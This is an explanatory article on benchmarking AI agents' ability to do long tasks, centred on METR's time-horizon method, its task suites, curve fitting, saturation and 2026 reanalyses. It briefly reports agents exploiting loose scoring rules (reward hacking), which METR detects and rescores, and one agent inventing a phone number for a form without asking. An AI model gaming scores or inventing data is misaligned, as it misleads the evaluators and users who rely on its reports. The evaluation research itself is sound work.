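# Measuring whether AI can do long tasks, handle chaotic ones and learn new skills quickly

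## What are the three abilities, and why do most benchmarks miss them?

AI researchers measure what their systems can do mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results, used as a proxy for a broader ability that nobody can observe directly. GSM8K, for example, is a proxy for mathematical reasoning. It consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a program checks whether each answer matches the stored one.

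A benchmark score is useful only if the tasks represent the ability being measured. Psychologists, who faced this problem long ago with personality tests, use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it does. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

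Most benchmarks set short problems with exact instructions and known answers. Much paid work is very different, and it draws on three abilities that are hard to see in benchmark scores. The first is finishing long tasks. Length is usually measured in human time, meaning how long a suitably skilled person takes to complete the task, regardless of how long the AI runs. The second is handling chaotic tasks, where the instructions are imprecise, or the work involves live dealings with people or changing systems, or both. The third is learning new facts and skills quickly, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, after allowing for what it already knew. The AI researcher François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on this idea.

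Questions about these abilities are mostly about agents. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal instead of giving one reply.

### A marketing campaign

In January 2025, Steve Newman, one of the engineers behind what became Google Docs, published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which lists signs that would show AI progress is fast. One sign is that AI starts to handle requests like "draft our next marketing campaign". That job doesn't fit into a tidy chat session, because whoever does it has to search the company's files for information about the product, the audience, the brand guidelines and past campaigns.

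Suppose a company gives the job to a newcomer, human or AI. The work takes weeks, and a mistake about the target audience in the first week spoils the advertising plan in the third, so the newcomer has to notice it and go back to fix it. The brief is vague, and it changes. The sales director wants something "fresher", the budget shrinks, and a rival launches a product halfway through. The newcomer also doesn't know the firm, and can't find out from the public internet which product the owner is attached to or that the legal team checks every price claim. The newcomer has to learn these things on the job and remember them from week to week.

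These difficulties tend to occur together, but a task can have one without the others. Fixing every spelling mistake in the comments of a huge codebase takes a long time but needs hardly any planning. Newman ruled out that sort of job in *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* (2023), where he suggested measuring software tasks by how long they take a human. Deciding whether an angry customer gets a refund takes five minutes but can be thoroughly chaotic. An employee can tell you in one second that the owner will hate a slogan, because of everything they have learned in ten years on the job.

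Length and learning are the hardest pair to separate. In a later essay, *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Newman writes that an engineer who finishes one piece of a large software project has more than the code. The engineer also understands the problem better, and may have learned a trick for testing or picked up a small hint that could combine with twenty others into a new approach. An agent that forgets everything after each piece loses all of this. Newman was one of three people who built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, and they could keep the whole system in their heads. His next company, Scalyr, took roughly 100 person-years, and running it depended on hunches that he and his colleagues had acquired by working on that system. Two projects recalled by one engineer are thin evidence for a general law, but it seems likely that a long enough task is partly a test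 of learning, even if nobody designed it as one.

### Why benchmark builders prefer short, closed problems

There are good reasons for this preference. The main ones, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), are that anyone can reproduce a result on a public benchmark, and that a clear metric shows policymakers how good current models are and researchers what remains unsolved. A program can also mark a million multiple-choice answers for almost nothing, whereas free text is more realistic but harder and more expensive to judge.

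Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from the leading conferences. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 81% scored systems at least partly by checking whether their answers exactly matched stored ones, and only 13% used human ratings at all. The sample stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that AI companies published independently, so it probably understates the share of newer tests built for agents.

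*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer workflows, describes long tasks as hard to audit. Small errors accumulate over many steps, and strong agents sometimes exploit loose scoring rules to earn credit without doing the intended work. Long tasks can also be expensive. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one experiment, in which agents wrote a C compiler, at about $20,000, which is too much to repeat it hundreds of times and average the results.

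A conventional benchmark version of the marketing campaign would probably provide a two-page product description and ask for the best of four slogans. This takes minutes instead of weeks of sustained work. The builder decides in advance which slogan is correct, so the system doesn't have to find out what the sales director meant or adapt when she changes her mind. The two pages contain everything relevant, and the next item concerns a different company, so the system never has to learn a firm's habits or use them later. Each of these choices makes the item easier to mark, but together they leave all three abilities untested.

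A high benchmark score may then overstate what an AI can do. Newman's 2023 post gives two examples. People once treated chess as a proxy for reasoning, but a search program with some rules of thumb could play very well without any general ability to reason. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but, in Newman's judgment, lacked the memory and reliability that practising law requires. The exam works for people because those who pass tend to have these other skills too. Kapoor and colleagues, including Newman, add that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to train on, so scores can rise faster than usefulness.

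Benchmarks can also make AI look less capable than it is. An agent may fail a task only because it meets a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it may contact a website, and this lowers its score. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, they let people step in to clear such obstacles. The agent succeeded after five interventions, only one of which was its own fault, because it had lost track of login details the researchers had given it. The logs also showed that it had invented a phone number for Apple's form without asking anyone. A pass/fail mark would have hidden both mistakes. But this was one run of one agent, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials can't rank models, since results may vary more by luck between runs than by ability between agents.

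### Ngo's "t-AGI" and Newman's signs

Much of this thinking builds on a comparison that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, published in May 2023 in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Ngo thought it unhelpful to treat AGI as a line that a system either has or hasn't crossed, so he proposed a scale. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have only time t for each one. The limit applies only to the humans.

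A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in a picture or tell whether a sentence is grammatical. One-hour tasks include taking exams and giving legal opinions, and one-day tasks include negotiating a business deal and becoming proficient with new software. A one-month AGI has to carry out medium-term plans coherently and supervise large projects, and the marketing campaign belongs roughly in this category. A one-year AGI has to do "basically everything", according to Ngo. He judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. He compared AI with experts because most people have so little practice at most tasks, such as chess, that beating them means very little.

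Ngo argued that time matters so much because staying coherent is difficult even for humans, and because the longer a model works, the further it drifts from the situations in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather less data.

This definition is clear, but nobody can test a system on "most cognitive tasks" against "most human experts". Newman liked the scale in 2023 but called it difficult to evaluate in practice. The evaluation group METR later made a narrower version workable with its time horizon, which measures how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability.

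One of Ngo's commenters had spent a month or two on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and by the end could list the consequences of a weaker laser almost at once. The commenter argued that AI would struggle with the month spent building new concepts, whereas summarising a 10,000-page book might take a person just as long and be far easier for a machine. Ngo replied that a month of novel lidar research is a one-month task, so his scale already covers it. That is true, but t does not measure how much a person must learn along the way, which can differ enormously between two month-long tasks. Ngo granted that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise guess.

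In January 2025, Newman sketched a slow and a fast scenario to forecast AI progress, then listed what the public would see if the fast one were true. Several of his signs concern long tasks: agents that follow a coherent plan for hours and seem likely to progress to months, and users who find increasingly long jobs worth paying and waiting for. Others concern chaotic tasks. AI would work outside the chat window in open settings such as the internet, make progress on questions without clear-cut answers, and resist scams. For learning, he looked for AI that could adapt to a workplace as a new hire does, and for a breakthrough in continuous learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience. The remaining signs, such as spending on data centres and gains from larger models, concern the inputs to progress more than these abilities.

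His assessments of the AI of that time are now out of date. He thought OpenAI's o1 and o3 models were mostly no better than their predecessors on tasks without clear-cut answers, and he saw no obvious progress on long-term memory. In another essay from early 2025, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, he wrote that he knew of no benchmark that required judgment or continuous learning. Assessments like these become outdated within months. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a mid-January prediction for time horizons on software tasks already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. Newman's signs have lasted better because they describe what to look for and don't depend on what AI could do when he wrote them.

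### Four tests of a good indicator

An indicator is a quantity that people track over time because they think it reveals an ability they can't observe directly. Newman's 2023 post gives an early set of criteria for milestones: they should be clear, matter to the course of AI, avoid proxies that only work for humans, and exclude flukes. His example of a fluke is a book from 1984 that drew interest only because a computer program, Racter, had written it. Combined with later work on benchmarks, these criteria reduce to four tests.

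A benchmark should report results in a unit that people can understand without knowing the test. A score of "74% on benchmark X" is informative only to people who know X, but a manager who has never seen the questions can understand hours of skilled work, or the number of examples a system needs before it gets a new procedure right.

A benchmark also needs room above current systems. It is saturated when too few unsolved items remain to tell strong systems apart. A benchmark can stay unsaturated after AI reaches human level, since models can still differ above that point. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the noise expected in that gap, which gives a ratio R. Its index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and close to 0 when it is large. Of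 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation.

The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how the noise is computed. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If the best model gets 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best gets 85%, the test has an index of about 0.79 when treated as 20 questions, which makes it look highly saturated, but only about 0.01 when treated as 400. Across the 60 benchmarks, the ranking stays much the same under either treatment (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not visibly less saturated than others. Neither were those with secret test questions, although the sample had only four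 of these, which is too few to settle the matter.

Comparing AI with people helps give a benchmark score meaning. The OECD, which has built its own AI capability indicators, reasons that human abilities stay relatively fixed while AI changes, so a scale based on them remains easy to interpret. Only 32% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline. The choice of people for the comparison matters, as Ngo recognized, and a system that equals lawyers on the bar exam may not resemble them on any other measure.

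Finally, there should be evidence that the indicator tracks real work. Of the reviewed benchmarks, 53% came with some evidence of validity and 31% with a comparison to a more realistic setting. Newman's most direct suggestion in 2023 was to take open requests for fixes in public software projects and count how many AI solutions the maintainers accept. He noted that once AI can handle a type of request, people will use it to clear those requests, leaving the ones AI can't do. The acceptance rate could then stay flat or even fall while AI improves. Using a fixed set of requests would solve that, but the maintainers could still change, and the old solutions may end up in the training data.

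## How is the length of task an AI can finish measured?

METR, a nonprofit, measures its best-known metric, the time horizon, in hours of skilled human work. Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They had two main complaints about existing benchmarks. Individual tests were saturating faster and faster, and no common scale covered models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 (2025). A test hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 can't measure GPT-2's ability, because GPT-2 fails every question.

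Kwa and colleagues had people do a large set of tasks, recorded how long each took, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. Agents tend to succeed on the short tasks and fail on the long ones. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its predicted success rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of rating AI this way, but their measure covers only a fixed set of mostly software tasks, and an agent has to reach a passing standard instead of beating most experts.

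METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, suggests that tasks that take people longer may be harder for AI because agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair mistakes will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, and getting better at this is one way for their horizons to grow.

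### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. A collection called HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven difficult problems in machine-learning research engineering, all rated at eight hours. The other 66, called software atomic actions (SWAA), are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote these to measure models from before 2023 as well.

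One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips that makes a tool for testing share-trading strategies run 30 times faster. Kwa and colleagues judge that tasks shorter than about an hour are too short to be paid projects of their own.

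A program scores every task, so the instructions have to be exact and the result checkable. The marketing campaign from the previous section could not be in this suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new measurements, adds that a task has to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. As Newman wanted in 2023, this rules out bulk work like correcting every spelling mistake in a codebase. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

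### Timing people

To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do them. These people, whom METR calls baseliners, have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For the original study, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

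A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, calculated by multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. Suppose three people finish a task in 30 minutes, one hour and four hours. The ordinary average is 110 minutes, but the geometric mean is about 76, because one slow worker has less influence on it. The geometric mean also suits a method that works in doublings, where the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten to twenty.

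Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. This makes little difference for the very short tasks, where 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, but it matters more for HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, where only 286 of 558 did. Someone who gives up after six hours has no effect on the recorded length, even though the failure suggests that the task is long or hard. Excluding failures therefore probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that taking them into account would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Kwa and colleagues had no usable human time for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they estimated the lengths themselves.

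The baseliners also start each task without prior knowledge of it, which greatly affects what a horizon means. Kwa and colleagues tested this effect on a small set of fixes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If the ratios from that small test hold more widely, someone who knows the project well would need only 7 to 24 minutes.

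### From attempts to a horizon

Before the main test, METR tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks to choose its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. The model then attempts each task in the main suite several times. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR later used six. METR then uses automated checks and human reviewers to find reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring, and rescores the affected runs. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

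Every run must be counted as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have a yes-or-no result, but others produce a score, such as how much faster a program became. For these, the analysts set a threshold that represents human performance. In HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the baseliners were also trying to reach. In RE-Bench, where the task length is fixed at eight hours, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

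The analysts then fit a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the h and b that best match the agent's record of passes and fails. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half.

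For example, an agent might have a horizon of four hours and a b of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the bracket equals 2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.2, which the formula converts to a success rate of about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, and its predicted success rate is about 23%. Each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion, about 45% in this case.

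The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, or a factor of about five, so the agent's 80% horizon is around 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. At 90% the example agent's horizon would be 19 minutes, and at 99% just over one minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

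The method is similar to item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams and which estimates an item's difficulty from the pattern of who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues instead base difficulty on how long a task takes humans, so they can report an agent's ability in hours. This assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of human time, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds almost no increase in difficulty as human time rises from two to 30 minutes.

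Some tasks are close variants of each other, and a large family of variants could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine variants of one task count as three tasks in total.

A 50% success rate at a given task length reflects a mix of tasks the agent always completes, tasks it never completes, and tasks it completes only some of the time. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

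A horizon is based on how long tasks take people, but it is also often mistaken for the time an AI can work on its own. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write code in one go and look up less.

### The seven-month doubling

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, so horizons have grown exponentially. From 2019 to early 2025 they doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date, but both fitted the data much worse.

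GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. The current version of the paper gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The horizon doubled between 11 and 12 times in about six years, slightly faster than once every seven months, because o3 lies well above the trend line. Kwa and colleagues took this as a sign that progress may have sped up since 2024.

Kwa and colleagues calculated the confidence interval by resampling the data 10,000 times, first the task families, then the tasks, then the runs, and refitting the trend each time. This showed that the errors are largely shared between models. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend hardly changes. They are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon.

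To see what had improved, the researchers read the records of 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that had already gone wrong, and o1 only twice. But o1 abandoned tasks too early 16 times, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison is slightly unfair to o1 because its failures came from harder tasks, but it supports the idea that horizons grew partly because models learned to recover from mistakes. Agents still had trouble when feedback was unclear or they had to look for information, and they did worse on tasks with higher messiness scores.

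Kwa and colleagues also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The time horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. They suspect the difference comes from the estimates of how long the SWE-bench problems take humans. These estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, and they may be especially low for the easier problems. That would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth appear too fast.

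If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Kwa and colleagues presented this as a naive extrapolation because the trend could change and real work may be harder than their tasks.

### More tasks and a steeper trend

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks in the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly because some descriptions were confusing or some scoring programs were faulty or easy to exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

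METR measured 14 models again. The estimates for six of them, in minutes and with confidence intervals in brackets, changed as follows:

| Model | Change | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (1106) | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
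| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. METR considers the enlarged suite better overall, but accepts that it measures something slightly different.

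The choice of start date affects the doubling time even more than the choice of tasks does. On the enlarged suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Adding the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to cover the whole period since 2019 gives 196 days, the same as before. Horizons that double every 196 days grow about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about sevenfold for 131 days and seventeenfold for 89 days.

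At the same time, METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, the change lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, and METR attributes only a small share of the overall changes to them. They do show that a horizon depends on the scaffold as well as the model. o3 did measurably better with the old scaffold, for reasons METR couldn't identify.

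### Too few long tasks

To find an agent's 50% point, the analysts need shorter tasks that it mostly passes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. When an agent passes nearly every task, they can tell that its horizon is long but have little evidence of how long. Even in January, METR wrote that the enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, warns against taking the number literally because the task suite was nearly saturated and had far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones. The human completion times for the long tasks were also more likely to be guesses.

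The bottom of that interval, 5.3 hours, is the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the interval alone is compatible with no progress between the two models. That is very unlikely, because the two estimates share errors and both models faced nearly the same tasks, so comparing them is safer than reading either number alone. The top of the interval is a more serious problem, because METR couldn't use its tasks to distinguish a 66-hour horizon from a 12-hour one. An agent with a 66-hour horizon could do a job of more than a working week, while one with a 12-hour horizon would usually fail at it.

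On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, were unreliable with the current tasks. METR had designed the measure partly to avoid saturation, but it had become saturated at the top a little over a year after its introduction. Readers could still use it to tell weaker models apart, though not to tell how far ahead the strongest ones were.

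### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They were mainly interested in abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The suite also includes a few judgment tasks, on which the models did worse than on coding.

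*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from the news site The Information. "About a working week" is a round number without a confidence interval, so it can't support fine comparisons between models. But if it is roughly right, the new tasks have extended the measure well beyond the old 16-hour limit.

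It is less clear whether progress has sped up. The original result was a doubling every seven months, for the period since 2019. Both news reports give it as four months, a figure that comes from later fits to models since 2023, and this makes the new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, look like a slight acceleration. The new time is shorter than the 131 days that METR found in January for models since 2023, but longer than the 89 days it found for models since 2024. The tasks also differ, so the safest reading is that fast exponential growth has continued. At the new rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

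METR's main caution, according to Faisal, is that most human times in the new suite are estimates. The reason is probably cost. Half of the human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. At that rate, METR would need about six attempts to get three successful timings of a 40-hour task. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, it would have to pay for about 240 hours of skilled work. Ten or eleven such tasks would take as many hours as all the human timing in the original study.

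Errors in estimated task times could affect the horizon and the doubling time differently. If every estimate is 50% too long, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. It changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task, as Kwa and colleagues suspected for SWE-bench. Suppose the estimators are right about one-hour tasks but think that 20-hour tasks take 40 hours. An apparent rise in the horizon from one hour to 40 (5.3 doublings) would really be a rise to 20 (4.3 doublings), and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 4.4 months. Even an error this large, which would halve the best model's horizon, would slow the trend only moderately.

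Progress in 2026 has still been faster than people close to the measurements expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, or a working week, more than a month before the end of the year, though on different tasks from those she had in mind. Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon in mid-2028 at the earliest, but it is now only about two doublings away. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI will reach it around the middle of 2027.

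## How far can a time horizon be trusted as tasks grow longer?

Researchers inside and outside METR reanalysed its earlier time-horizon data several times in 2026. Most of them trust the estimate of the doubling time more than the estimate of any single model's horizon.

### One model's horizon

The best-studied case is Claude Opus 4.6, which has a published horizon of about 12 hours and a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much that estimate depends on choices in the analysis. One of these choices, a penalty the software applied to steep curves, was a mistake, and removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

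The choice of curve is harder to settle. In one test, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its performance strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the logistic curve has a single slope. When a strong model fails a few tasks that should be trivial, the fit can account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon fell while the 80% horizon rose, almost doubling to more than two hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data at the far end to constrain the curve.

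METR tried several other changes to the analysis of Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

These estimates are all inside the confidence interval, though the last is only barely so. But they are all lower than the published figure, so Opus 4.6's real horizon on this kind of task was probably less than 12 hours.

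A company could in principle train on the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't. Almost all of the difference comes from a few RE-Bench problems, including one that Opus 4.5 failed on every run and Opus 4.6 passed on every run. METR suspects that this only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes an interview in which METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight hours or to 20.

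### Errors in the human times

The analysis treats each task's human time as exact, but METR found that these times are noisy. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR had estimated a task's length before timing anyone, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. Most human times in the November suite are estimates, so if they are no better than the old ones, a task rated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

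The longest tasks in a suite are probably shorter than they look, because they rank that high partly through random errors that overestimated their human times. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the human times, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a data set with no noise. The result suggests that Opus 4.6's true horizon is 25–40% shorter than the published one, but METR calls the correction very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

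ErnestScribbler, working outside METR, looked at the same problem in November 2026 and found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals for horizons by only 14%. But if METR's baseliners were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another, this systematic error would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

Such differences between people matter even more when asking whether AI has overtaken them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's baseliners. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of more than 800,000 years (*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*). But if people with better incentives would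 do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the horizon falls to 35.9 minutes. Human and AI reliability both fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in either curve can greatly shift the point where they cross.

METR (2026) puts little weight on its baseliners' success rates, explaining that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task and that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners. This is a good reason to distrust the crossing point, but it also means METR's data can't show how reliable a well-motivated expert would be on the same tasks.

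### The trend

ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Even the factor of 2.3 equals only 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would shift the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon by about four months in either direction.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though, which could change the slope. Those tasks would then look too short, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and the real growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it. METR, crediting Tom Cunningham, acknowledges a related problem in which a consistent error in the estimated times of long tasks could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025. It is less worried about the long-run trend because its tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, which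 is much larger than most errors of this sort would be.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks in the original suite take between one and four hours, the range in which the best models made their progress in 2025. Descriptions of such tasks were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. The post also suggested that the logistic curve may produce an exponential trend almost automatically.

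A METR employee answered the second objection by fitting other curves, including a deliberately crude one, and the trend was still exponential. The employee thought the trend was exponential because the task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. A commenter pointed out that Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the suite, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The doubling therefore depends heavily on how scores are converted to hours. That conversion is reasonable if the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI, but it can't be checked from the scores alone. METR largely agreed with the first objection, and one of the original authors put the small number and narrow range of tasks near the top of his own list of problems.

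A robust trend in the past also doesn't settle what comes next. Jonas Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to the data from the enlarged suite. They fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. One reason to expect faster than exponential growth, which METR mentions, is that a true AGI would have an infinite horizon. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, as of January 2026, changing the assumptions about this kind of acceleration could move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Extrapolating to a one-month horizon in mid-2027 assumes that the present rate continues.

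### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

A graph of time horizons gives every doubling equal space. This is fair only if going from three minutes to 30 minutes requires about as much improvement as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian and Drew Nguyen tested this assumption in October 2026 with results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks.

One analysis replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The only constraint was that tasks could not get easier as human time increased. A second analysis used item response theory to give each task its own difficulty, then compared the difficulties with the human times. On tasks held back from the fitting, both methods predicted success better than the straight line did.

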